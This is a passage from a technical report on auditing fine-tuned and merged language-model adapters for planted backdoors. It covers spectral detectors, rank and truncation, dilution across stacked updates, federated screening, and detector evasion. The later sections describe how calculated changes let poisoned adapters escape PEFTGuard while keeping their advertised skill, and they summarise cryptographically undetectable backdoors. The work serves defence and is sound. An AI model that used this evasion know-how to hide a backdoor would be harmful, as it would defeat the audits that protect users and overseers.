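| 16 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 32 | 99.33% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 64 | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
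| 128 | 98.67% | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| 256 | 100% (same rank as training) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 512 | 98.99% | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1,024 | 98.67% | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 2,048 | 96.00% | 0.995 | 0.960 |

Both detectors did slightly worse at rank 2,048. PADBench has only 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters at each rank other than 256, so PEFTGuard's 96% means about four mistakes in 100. Rank 2,048 is also an extreme case, because the adapter has 2,048 × (4,096 + 4,096) trainable numbers for each matrix, or 16.8 million, the same number as the full matrix.

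Z-PEFT's results are less surprising than they look, because it computes its statistics separately for each attention head. In Llama 2 7B, a head's block has 128 rows, so it can't have more than 128 nonzero singular values, even with a rank-2,048 adapter. The limits on the block's entropy and concentration are therefore the same for all adapter ranks from 128 upwards.

The table covers only one attack, with every adapter drawn from the Hard dataset and sharing the same trigger, base model and two kinds of updated matrix. The classifiers had to recognize a known attack in adapters of a different size, which is much easier than recognizing a new attack. Even this result depends on the training data, since Z-PEFT's AUC at rank 256 was only 0.887 when it was trained on a more varied mixture.

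These results also don't make a high-rank adapter easier to explain. Each rank-2,048 adapter has up to 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 directions, and the classifier gives one score for all of them. An auditor who trusts the score still doesn't know which directions respond to the trigger or what they make the model do.

### Rank and the poisoned security filter

Lelle tested whether rank affects the attack itself. He trained 12 more adapters for his security filter on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, six at rank 8 and six at rank 32. At each rank, three had no poisoned examples in their training data and three had 25. The table compares them with his rank-16 adapters by the spread of norms across each adapter's matrices, the statistic that had best separated poisoned from clean adapters at rank 16.

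| Rank | Attack success with 25 poisoned examples | Spread, clean (× 10⁻⁴) | Spread, poisoned (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% (mean of 3 runs) | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 |
| 16 | 100% | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 |
| 32 | 100% (mean of 3 runs) | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 |

(The poisoned range at rank 16 comes from the 30 adapters with 15 to 24 poisoned examples.)

The rank limit weakened the backdoor without hurting the advertised task. At rank 8, the backdoor worked only about half the time, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 95% and 97% at every rank. Lelle concludes that the attack gets stronger as rank rises, but the evidence for this between ranks 16 and 32 is weak. The 100% at rank 16 appears to come from a single run, and three runs with 24 poisoned examples averaged 93.9%. In PADBench, backdoor success also rose with rank, but unevenly. Its Hard backdoors worked on 58.5%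 of triggered prompts at rank 8, 81.6% at rank 64, 73.4% at rank 128 and 92.6% at rank 256.

A low rank is not much of a defence, however. The attacker chooses the rank and can add more poisoned examples.

The spread of norms separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at both new ranks. With three adapters in each group, a meaningless statistic would do this 5% of the time at a given rank and one time in 400 at both. Lelle had already chosen the statistic on the rank-16 adapters, so this is better evidence for it than the original result, at least for this base model and task. The statistic worked even at rank 8, where the backdoor itself was unreliable.

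Lelle flagged any rank-16 adapter with a spread above 1.052, but this threshold did not work at ranks 8 or 32. It missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. An auditor therefore needs clean adapters of the rank being audited to set a new threshold.

Rank may not be the only cause of the shift. Lelle kept the other settings fixed, including α = 16, so the scale α/r fell from 2 at rank 8 to 0.5 at rank 32. His formula for the norms omits this scale. Including it reverses the order of the clean spreads, which become 1.55–1.63 at rank 8 and 0.63–0.64 at rank 32. The threshold fails to transfer with or without the scale, but an auditor who matched adapters by rank and ignored α could also set the threshold wrongly.

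### Recovering the update after full fine-tuning

A fully fine-tuned model has no separate B and A, but the auditor can subtract the base weights, ΔW = W − W₀, and apply the same SVD to the difference. The base weights must come from the exact version that was fine-tuned. If the auditor subtracts another version, the difference will also include the changes between the two versions.

Auditing fine-tuned weights without subtracting the original weights can miss a large change. Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix with the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) into one with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). Both matrices have singular values of 2 and 1, so comparing those values shows no difference. Subtracting the original matrix gives an update with the rows (−2, 1) and (2, −1). Its largest singular value is 3.16, larger than any in the original matrix.

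*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) compares the singular values of whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. The largest ones grew, while the rest hardly changed. The update could still involve many directions, because singular directions can rotate while the singular values stay the same. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) proposes that such rotations are the main reason supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) can make a model generalize less well.

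Rounding also affects the subtraction. Developers often store models in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. For weights near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical entry in Lelle's Llama updates is about 0.00018. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* converts both sets of weights to a more precise format before subtracting them, which avoids further rounding but can't restore the precision lost when the weights were saved.

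Suppose someone merges a rank-16 adapter into a matrix of width 4,096, and the update has entries of about 0.0002 and 16 equal singular values. Each singular value is then about 0.2. The rounding errors behave roughly like random noise, with a largest singular value of about 0.0045. This noise has some strength in every direction, so the recovered update strictly has full rank, but the 16 original directions still stand out clearly.

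### How many directions does full fine-tuning use?

The usual measure of a matrix's effective rank is the number of directions needed to hold 90% of the sum of squared singular values. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) applies it to models fully fine-tuned on code and mathematics. The original weight matrices needed about 2,000 of their 4,096 directions, and the updates had similar spectra. Even at the earliest checkpoint, the updates needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has. The number rose with more training data, and was higher in the MLP than in attention and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

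The number of directions an update needs can depend on how unfamiliar the new data is. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that updates to a model that controls robots needed more directions when the robot arm in the new data had not appeared in the original training data.

Random noise also produces counts like these, so they don't necessarily rule out reading a full update one direction at a time. By the standard formula for large random matrices, a square matrix of pure noise needs about 51% of its directions to reach 90%, or about 2,100 directions at a width of 4,096. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* points out that adding weak random noise to a weight matrix gives a spectrum like the one after full fine-tuning.

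*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) makes the comparison directly with a different measure, the number of singular values greater than 1% of the largest. By this measure, a supervised fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank, and the difference between two random initializations of the same model, which contains no learning, had 99.6%.

An update can still have a few dominant directions and score high on such measures. Suppose 16 directions hold half of an update's total squared size and random noise holds the other half. Reaching 90% of the total then takes about 1,600 directions, because noise directions must supply another 40%. Yet each of the 16 is about eight times as strong as the strongest noise direction. A more useful measure for an auditor would be the number of singular values too large to be explained by noise of the same overall size.

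For supervised fine-tuning, then, a high rank does not show whether the learned change is simple or complicated. There is less evidence for reinforcement learning. TinyLoRA improved a model's mathematics by training only 13 numbers, which shows how small an update can be but not what structure it has when training can change every weight. WeightWatch detected backdoors from reinforcement learning using only the 20 strongest directions of each update, so at least in those models, these directions contained some sign of the backdoor.

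### New directions in LoRA-trained models

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular directions of whole weight matrices before and after training:

1. Take the ten strongest singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each one with every singular direction of the original matrix.
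3. If the highest similarity is below a chosen threshold, count the direction as new. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these "intruder dimensions".

The original directions span the whole space, so a new direction is a mixture of them that doesn't closely match any single one. In 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all of them has a similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

LoRA training produced new directions in Llama 2 7B at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had no new directions and resembled the fully fine-tuned model. The scaling factor α also mattered. In RoBERTa models, new directions appeared at every rank when α was 8, and there were fewer when α was twice the rank.

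Luong and Chen found that the largest singular values of LoRA updates were much smaller than those of the pretrained weights. New directions could still be among the ten strongest, because the tenth-strongest direction can be far weaker than the first. Training settings also differ between studies, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found more new directions at higher learning rates.

Ordinary LoRA training on harmless tasks produces new directions, so a new direction is not a sign of harm. A classifier trained to find unusual directions in a mix of LoRA and fully fine-tuned models might only learn to tell the two apart. Their structural difference is also a reason not to expect detectors trained on LoRA adapters to work on full updates, and PADBench contains no fully fine-tuned models to test this on.

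To test what the new directions do, Shuttleworth and colleagues then weakened the strongest one in each matrix and left everything else unchanged. They measured the model's accuracy on the new task and its forgetting, which is the increase in its prediction error on text like its original training data. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B adapters trained on mathematics.

| Adapter rank | Strength kept | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
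|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70% | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| 64 | 70% | +0.3% | −14.2% |
| 64 | 30% | −5.8% | −29.1% |
| 256 | 70% | +0.5% | −15.5% |
| 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |

Weakening the new directions reduced forgetting in every case, whereas weakening original directions of similar strength increased it. This is good evidence that the new directions cause forgetting. The most prominent direction in the weights also may not hold the advertised skill, since removing most of its strength at rank 256 hardly affected mathematics accuracy. At rank 16, however, the model lost 15% of its accuracy after the same reduction. The task seems to depend more on each direction when fewer are available.

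### Could truncation discard the harmful part?

An auditor faced with 4,096 directions per matrix might keep the strongest 16 and ignore the rest. By a standard theorem, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other rank-16 matrix is closer to the full update in Frobenius norm. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* measures what such a cut loses:

T_r = (σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

T_r is the share of the update's squared size that lies outside its r strongest directions. It measures the error in the weights but does not directly measure the error in behaviour, which it can overstate or understate.

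Truncating an update can remove a backdoor even when it keeps almost all of the update's squared Frobenius norm. Suppose an update has 16 singular values of 1 and one of 0.2. Truncating it at rank 16 discards T₁₆ = 0.04/16.04, or 0.25%, of the squared norm. If the discarded direction responds to a trigger, and a triggered input has a component of 20 along it, that direction adds a vector of length 4 to the output. Each of the other 16 directions adds a vector of length 1 when an ordinary input has a component of 1 along it.

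Suppose an update has 16 singular values of 1 and 4,080 of 0.05. Then T₁₆ is 39%, but the discarded part changes the output by at most 0.05 for any input of length 1. The largest discarded singular value, σᵣ₊₁, is therefore more useful to an auditor than T_r. The error at each matrix is at most σᵣ₊₁ times the length of the input, though small errors at many matrices can add up.

Weak directions do matter in some models. *SMoA* (2026) cites experiments by Staats and colleagues in which removing small singular values from weight matrices made models worse at predicting text, especially after alignment training or fine-tuning. Those experiments removed singular values from the full weight matrices rather than from the updates, so they are only indirect evidence. *RandLoRA* (2025) argues that the directions LoRA leaves out can be crucial for complex tasks.

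Lelle's result at rank 8 is another reason for caution, because eight directions per matrix were enough for the ordinary task but not for a reliable backdoor. If truncating a finished update has a similar effect, the truncated version could pass every ordinary test and still lack the behaviour the auditor is looking for. But the two may behave differently, because an adapter trained at rank 8 can adjust to the limit during training and a truncated update can't.

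WeightWatch's success with fully fine-tuned models counts against the worry that harm usually lies in the weak directions. But a direction that can be used to detect an active backdoor may not be enough to produce it. An attack could also lie in a direction too weak to separate from the noise. In a large square matrix with random noise, a direction less than half as strong as the largest noise singular value doesn't stand out in the spectrum, and the SVD mixes it with the noise.

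An auditor could test truncation on fully fine-tuned models with known backdoors. For each r, they would add only the r strongest directions of every update to the base model, then measure ordinary accuracy and the attack success rate. Adding only the discarded directions would show whether the backdoor still works without the strong ones. If attack success recovered only at a much higher r than ordinary accuracy did, an r chosen to preserve ordinary accuracy would be too low for a safe audit.

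## Many updates stacked on one model

A long series of low-rank updates can change every direction of a weight matrix, as one run of full fine-tuning can. Updates accumulate when users merge adapters from a hub into one model, when developers keep training a model on new tasks after its release, and when organizations train an adapter together by averaging their changes. An auditor of such a model has to decide whether to examine the separate updates, their sum, or both.

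### How rank accumulates

After t updates, a weight matrix has become

W_t = W₀ + C_t, where C_t = ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔW_t.

C_t is the running total. For any input x, C_t x is a sum of vectors ΔWᵢx, and the vector from update i always lies in a space of at most rᵢ dimensions. The sum therefore lies in a space with at most r₁ + … + r_t dimensions, so

rank(C_t) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t.

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) gives this limit as tr after t tasks, for a method that merges a new rank-r adapter into the model after each task. At rank 16, the combined change to a matrix of width 4,096 can reach full rank after 256 updates, since 256 × 16 = 4,096.

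The updates may also use far fewer directions. If all 256 updates write to the same 16 output directions, their total has a rank of at most 16. *MLoRA* (2026) tracks the effective rank and stable rank of the total over a sequence of tasks. It reports that both stay high when training evens out the singular values, which it says prevents the rank from collapsing. The number of past updates therefore doesn't reliably predict how many directions an auditor will find.

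Two adapters can also be written as one by joining their factors. Put the columns of B₂ to the right of those of B₁, and the rows of A₂ below those of A₁:

[B₁ B₂] × [A₁ above A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

Each Bᵢ must include its own scale α/r, because the two adapters may use different ones. The joined B has r₁ + r₂ columns and the joined A has r₁ + r₂ rows, and the QR shortcut works on the pair as it does on any other adapter. Adding the factors instead of joining them gives the wrong answer, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which belong to neither adapter.

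With 256 adapters of rank 16, each of the two joined factors has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so together they take up twice as much space as the full matrix. Unlike the full matrix, they still preserve which columns and rows came from which adapter.

### What merging discards

When someone merges the updates into the base model and keeps only the result, an auditor with the original W₀ can recover the sum of the updates, C_t, but not the individual updates. Suppose C₂ has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). The first update could have had the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0), and the second (0, 0) and (0, 1). Or the first could have had the rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), and the second (−7, 0) and (0, 0). The SVD splits C₂ into the same two pieces whatever the real updates were.

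The total also doesn't show any change that a later update reversed. An auditor investigating an incident from last month might find nothing wrong with today's total, even if the model was harmful at the time. *Compress then Merge* (2026), which presents a method for merging several adapters into one low-rank adapter, warns that merging makes it harder to trace behaviour to the original providers and to audit safety.

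Saved checkpoints solve most of this problem, because W_t − W_{t−1} is the latest update apart from rounding. But rounding matters more with repeated merging. Bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00004 to a stored weight of that size leaves it unchanged. Merging three such updates one at a time would not change that weight, but adding them together first would move it to the next value.

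Keeping the original adapter files avoids this loss and takes little storage. A rank-16 adapter covering every attention and MLP matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at two bytes each. A sequence of 256 such adapters takes about 21 GB, while 256 full copies of the model would take 4 TB.

### Dilution

The squared Frobenius norm of a sum of updates is

‖C_t‖² = Σ‖ΔWᵢ‖² + 2Σ⟨ΔWᵢ, ΔWⱼ⟩,

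where the second sum covers every pair and ⟨ΔWᵢ, ΔWⱼ⟩ multiplies matching entries of two updates and adds the results. Two updates are orthogonal if this number is zero. Suppose 100 mutually orthogonal updates all have norm s and one of them is harmful. The squared norm of the total is 100s², so the harmful update holds 1% of it. An auditor who inspects that update alone has all of its squared norm to examine and no background.

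Overlap between the clean updates makes the dilution worse. If the 99 clean updates each have norm s and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, their sum has a squared norm of 99s² + 99 × 98 × 0.5s² = 4,950s². If a harmful update also has norm s and is orthogonal to all of them, its share of the total squared norm falls to 0.02%.

Some statistics are better than others at revealing one harmful update among many clean ones. Suppose 99 clean updates each have 16 singular values of 1, the harmful update has only one, of 4, and no two updates share any input or output directions. Each update then has a squared norm of 16, and the total has the same singular values as the individual updates combined. Concentration, the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them, is 1 for the harmful update and 0.06 for a clean one. For the total, it is 4/1,588, or 0.0025, which looks harmless.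 But the total's largest singular value is still 4, and the next is 1. If the harmful update also had 16 singular values of 1, the total's singular values would not reveal it.

An update's share of the squared norm may reveal little, as a real set of adapters shows. Aharon and colleagues measured four public adapters for Llama 3.1 8B that had passed their checks and tested each alone on GSM8K. The unmodified model scored 70.7%.

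| Adapter | Frobenius norm | Share of summed squared norms | GSM8K score alone | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.62 | 97.7% | 66.0% | −4.7 |
| Code | 1.73 | 1.1% | 68.5% | −2.2 |
| Medical | 1.55 | 0.8% | 72.3% | +1.6 |
| General language | 1.07 | 0.4% | 65.4% | −5.3 |

The code score comes from the first step of a sequential merge. The general-language adapter did about as much damage as the mathematics adapter, although its squared norm was only 1/240 as large. The scores have standard errors of about 1.3 points, so it is uncertain which loss was larger. Still, an auditor who checked only the largest contribution to the total would have missed one of the two main causes. This was accidental damage to a skill, and a deliberately harmful update might behave differently.

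### Effects in combination

For a fixed input h to one matrix, the effects of several updates add exactly. *Palette* (2026), which combines adapters that relax a model's refusals for authorized users, uses this to limit side effects. If each of N adapters changes the output by a vector of length at most ε on inputs outside its own subject, together they change it by at most Nε. For example, a hundred adapters with ε = 0.01 change it by at most 1. The paper states that this bound does not extend to a whole transformer block, because the block includes nonlinear steps, and does not guarantee that refusals stay unchanged.

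Two updates can therefore each pass inspection and still produce a new behaviour together, as in the earlier example of an MLP unit that activates only when both are present. Measurements on language models suggest that real combinations vary.

When Aharon and colleagues added all four Llama adapters at full strength, the GSM8K score fell by 10.4 points to 60.3%, close to the 10.6-point loss predicted by adding the separate changes in the table. On Mistral 7B, a mathematics adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and a general-language adapter lowered it by 13.3. Together they lowered it by only 5.1, about half the loss that adding the separate changes would predict. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this gap could be partly chance. On HumanEval, a programming test, the four Llama adapters together lowered the score by 18.3 points. The code adapter alone lowered it by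 3.0, but the researchers did not test the other three alone, so the size of any interaction is unknown.

Overlapping output directions explain little of the performance lost when updates are merged. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) explains that updates interfere when they push the output in similar directions. Aharon and colleagues tested a merge that removes from each new update any part lying in output directions already used by earlier ones. The GSM8K score rose from 61.5% with an ordinary merge to 63.5%, still seven points below the unmodified model. The 61.5% came from a repeat of the ordinary merge, which scored slightly higher than the first run. An auditor therefore can't treat orthogonal updates as independent in their effects.

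*HiP-LoRA* (2026) reports larger losses, with scores changing by an average of 13.8 points after merging standard LoRA adapters. It says that adapters that may be benign alone can, when added together, push the model far from its pretrained state. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that merging adapters in language models changed behaviour as well as accuracy by bringing back unintended reasoning text, which the paper attributes to conflicts in the final layers. Neither result involves a backdoor, but both suggest that approving each adapter separately is not enough to approve the merged model.

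Training choices may affect how well adapters combine, though the clearest measurements come from image classifiers. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) trained LoRA adapters on eight image tasks, at ranks from 16 to 256 and for 8 to 2,048 steps. Higher ranks improved accuracy after merging, but long training reduced it. Training an adapter longer to improve its performance on its own task may therefore make it merge less well with others.

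Merging software may also change the updates. Aharon and colleagues found that multiplying all four Llama updates by 0.5 restored the GSM8K score to 70.5%. A search over multipliers on practice problems produced a multiplier of −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, which reverses the adapter's effect at each matrix. Other methods drop entries at random or delete small ones. Inspecting the original files doesn't cover these altered versions, so the auditor needs the merging method and its settings as well as the adapters.

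### Three auditing policies

Inspecting each update on arrival keeps other updates from diluting its signal, identifies who supplied a suspicious file, and works with detectors designed for single adapters. But false alarms accumulate: with a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, the chance of at least one in 100 clean updates is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Inspecting updates separately can also miss gradual drift. If 100 updates each contribute a singular value of 0.05 along the same input and output directions, no single update stands out, but their sum has a singular value of 5.

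Checking even one update requires the right starting model. An update trained after 50 others adapts to the vectors that the model produces with those 50 in place. Testing its behaviour on the original base model could reveal faults that users would never see, or miss faults that they would see.

Inspecting the running total of the updates covers the weights that people use and reveals gradual drift. However, summing the updates can dilute the signs of a single bad one, and suitable detectors are lacking. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT were trained on adapters that each came from a single training run, so their accuracy on a sum of 100 updates is unknown. An alarm about the total also doesn't identify which update caused it.

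The third policy combines the two. When an update arrives, the auditor inspects it and the new total, runs behavioural tests on the updated model and saves a checkpoint. If the auditor notices a fault after 100 updates, and the fault has persisted since it started, they can find the first faulty checkpoint by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most seven tests. The search requires either saved checkpoints or the adapter files.

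The first faulty checkpoint may not identify the whole cause. If updates 12 and 80 produce the fault together, the search identifies only update 80. To find the other update, the auditor has to rebuild the model repeatedly, leaving out a different earlier update each time, which is practical only if someone kept the updates.

A fixed sequence also makes interactions easier to test. A hundred updates have 4,950 possible pairs and about 10³⁰ possible combinations, but applying them in one fixed order produces only 100 versions of the model. Systems that choose adapters for each prompt lose this advantage. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters for each input to Llama 3.1 8B and merges them using input-dependent weights. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 adapters from 100, even before setting the merging weights, and there is no single combined update to inspect.

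The combined policy is the most defensible of the three, but it takes the most work and can still miss what its tests don't cover. For example, a backdoor can pass every checkpoint if nobody tries its trigger. None of the experiments described here compares the three policies on the same sequence of language-model updates.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, studied a simpler version of the problem in image classifiers. Their detector, MIST, checks whether a new version of a model has changed in an unusual way. Its "spectra" are not singular values. They are histograms of a layer's values before its nonlinear step, so MIST has to run the model:

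1. Split trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this 15 times.
2. For each class of image, build a histogram for the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning, using clean test images. Record the distance between the two histograms.
3. Compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these distances. They describe ordinary change.
4. Measure the same distances x for the update under test, and flag it if (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) exceeds a threshold meant to pass 99.9% of clean updates.

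The formula gives more weight to a change in a class that normally varies little. Pasini and colleagues tested ResNet18 classifiers on four datasets: CIFAR-10 (objects), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CelebA (faces). They used eight attacks, ranging from a visible patch to a slight warping of the whole image. They tested ten poisoned models for each combination of attack and dataset, and ten clean models per dataset, then repeated the test after inserting an extra clean fine-tuning step.

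| Dataset | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, extra step | Clean models flagged, out of 10 | Poisoned models missed, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 93% | 0, then 1 | 3, then 4 |
| SVHN | 95% | 88% | 0, then 2 | 8, then 3 |
| GTSRB | 100% | 90% | 0, then 2 | 0, then 0 |
| CelebA | 86% | 85% | 0, then 1 | 23, then 16 |

After the extra step, average accuracy fell from 95% to 89%. The detector missed fewer poisoned models (23 of 320, down from 34) but flagged six of 40 clean models, up from none. Ordinary drift would produce this pattern if it increased all the distances while the threshold stayed the same.

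The decline that Pasini and colleagues call graceful followed a single extra step. Six out of 40 is a false-positive rate of 15%, but the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 6% to 30%. If each of ten later clean updates had an independent 15% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 80%. The researchers suggest recomputing the reference when new clean data is available and leave long sequences of updates as an open question.

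The method also needs the original training data, which an adapter's user rarely has. On GTSRB, it estimates how 43 classes vary together from only 15 training runs and uses a statistical correction to make the estimate usable. The results support comparing a model with its predecessor, but they don't show that the same histograms or thresholds would work for a language model.

*SilentCall* (2026) provides a smaller comparison from language models, using backdoors that make an AI agent call software tools without the user's knowledge. After about 200 training steps, the distribution of weights had shifted 1.25 to 1.95 times as far in poisoned models as in a benign one. Matching the number of steps matters because the poisoned training set was about twice as large and full training took about twice as long. However, the study had only one benign training run, and one layer of Qwen3 4B gave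 a ratio of just 1.04 to 1.05, which could be ordinary variation between runs, according to the paper.

### Comparing updates from many clients

In federated training, many participants, called clients, train copies of the same adapter on their private data. A server averages their updates and sends back the result for another round. The average can have a rank as high as the sum of the clients' ranks, so the server usually compresses it to the original rank. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the total without seeing any client's update. This protects private data, but the server must then use the second policy because it can inspect only the total.

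Backdoors can build up in such a system. In *INDEXGUARD*, Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026) trained language models with ten clients, two of which poisoned 5% of their data. Over 30 rounds, the attack success rate approached 100% while ordinary accuracy stayed largely stable. Three malicious clients were much more effective when they shared a trigger than when they used different ones. In a test with 10% poisoning, the shared trigger worked 83% of the time by round 5, while the different triggers averaged 33% by round 10.

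Their detector, IndexGuard, makes use of this agreement between attackers without revealing the values of any update:

1. Each client finds the K entries of its query and value adapter factors that changed most during the round.
2. It sends the server the positions of those entries, but not their values.
3. The server computes the overlap between every two lists, which is the number of shared positions divided by K.
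4. It groups clients with similar lists, flags smaller groups whose members agree unusually closely, and leaves those clients out of the average.

If K is 4 and two clients report positions {2, 5, 7, 9} and {2, 5, 8, 9}, their overlap is 0.75. Despite the ambiguity of B and A, positions in the raw factors are comparable here because every client starts the round from the same pair.

In an example with Llama 3.2 3B and 30 clients, nine of them malicious, the overlap between two clients ranged from 0.28 to 0.41 when both were malicious, from 0.24 to 0.33 when both were honest, and from 0.20 to 0.29 when only one was malicious. Some values fall in more than one range, so a single pair is often ambiguous, and the server has to use the pattern across the whole group.

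The main tests had 30 clients, six of them malicious, and covered two text-classification datasets with four attacks each and two datasets of toxic answers. The AUC for identifying malicious clients ranged from 0.982 to 1.000. With one attack held fixed, results were similar on three Llama models and slightly lower on the older language models BERT and RoBERTa. Filtering kept attack success low over 30 rounds but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news. Dogani and colleagues attribute this loss to excluding the malicious clients' data, most of which was clean.

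These are strong results for language models, but the problem is easier than screening a public hub. All the clients share a base model, adapter layout and training task, so the updates in each round can be compared with one another. The main tests also assume that the malicious clients are a minority, share a trigger and report their positions honestly. When the malicious clients misreported their positions, the AUC fell as low as 0.55. Detection is also harder when honest clients have very different data, though this effect was smaller in the tests. As the clients' data became more uneven, accuracy at identifying attackers who used rare-word triggers fell from 99.1% to 97.2%.

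## Attackers who know the detector, and what can be guaranteed

The published accuracies of the weight-based detectors were measured mostly on poisoned adapters whose makers did nothing to avoid detection, but real attackers can read the same papers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues state that they assume attackers do not adapt to WSD, and they call robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem. They expect disguising an update to weaken its backdoor, but did not test this. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test Z-PEFT on poisoned adapters that imitate the statistics of clean ones. Of the three groups, only Sun and colleagues tried to fool their own detector.

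### Altered adapters against PEFTGuard

Sun and colleagues took poisoned adapters for Llama-2-7B that classify film reviews and altered them with either random noise or changes calculated to mislead a detector. For the calculated changes, they assumed a strong attacker who has a second copy of PEFTGuard trained on the same data with the same settings. The table shows some of the results.

| Change to the adapters | Escaped detection | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
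|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Random noise (most damaging) | 0% | 64.6% | 79.3% |
| Calculated | 21% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Calculated | 34% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Calculated | 65% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| Calculated | 87% | 97.0% | 57.0% |
| Calculated | 92% | 44.9% | 13.9% |
| Calculated | 100% | 96.9% | 45.5% |
| Calculated | 100% | 83.4% | 40.8% |

Random noise never fooled the detector, even when it ruined the adapter's advertised skill, but this is weak evidence that the detector would resist an attacker. If a detector's score depends on D numbers in a roughly linear way, a random change moves the score about √D times less than the most effective change of the same size. PEFTGuard's input has just over a billion numbers, so the factor is about 33,000. PEFTGuard isn't linear, but the calculation shows why a detector can resist noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberately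 chosen change.

Sun and colleagues conclude that evading detection significantly degrades the model's overall performance, a considerable loss for the attacker. Their figures support this only in part, because evasion mainly weakened the backdoor. Ordinary accuracy, which a user would notice, did not fall when 65% of the adapters escaped detection, and it fell by 0.2 points in one of the two settings where every adapter escaped.

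Even that loss in backdoor success is smaller than the averages suggest. When 65% of the adapters escaped the detector, the mean success rate across all adapters, caught or not, was 79.1%. The ones that escaped must have averaged at least about 68%, since that would be their average even if every caught adapter had a perfect backdoor.

The setting with 100% escape and 96.9% accuracy is more worrying. Backdoor success averaged 45.5%, with a spread of 48.1 points. If the spread is the standard deviation over adapters, it is close to the largest possible for that mean (49.8 points), so most of the backdoors must have worked either nearly always or hardly ever. One can put a lower limit on the number that worked. Let x be an adapter's success rate, from 0 to 1. The quantity x − 5x(1 − x) is never above 1, and it is zero or negative whenever x is at most 0.8. Its average is therefore no larger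 than the share of adapters with a success rate above 80%. Here the average of x(1 − x) is

0.455 − 0.455² − 0.481² ≈ 0.017,

which gives a share of at least 37%. All of these adapters escaped, and since ordinary accuracy varied by only 0.8 points, nearly all of them must also have done their advertised job well.

An attacker needs only one such adapter. With a copy of the detector, they can test many candidates and upload the best, so the share of candidates that work matters more to them than the average success rate.

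The experiment covers one task, one base model and one detector. The attacker's copy of the detector also had exactly the right training data, though a real attacker could come close because PADBench is public. An auditor might do better by training a detector on private adapters, but the experiment did not test this. It also doesn't show how easily an attacker could fool WSD or Z-PEFT.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection finds

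A better detector might have caught the altered adapters, but for some models no practical detector can exist if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Anyone with the secret key to their backdoor can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. They call the backdoor undetectable if no algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one.

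Their most general result applies to any classifier but assumes the inspector can only send it inputs. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature and overrides the classifier's answer if it finds one. To find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, the inspector would have to forge a signature. An inspector who reads the weights couldn't forge one either, but might notice the extra component, which this construction does not hide.

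The white-box result, in which the inspector has all the weights and the training data, covers two kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer:

- Random Fourier Features networks, whose hidden units compute cosines. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.
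- Random ReLU networks, whose hidden units output max(0, z). The proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

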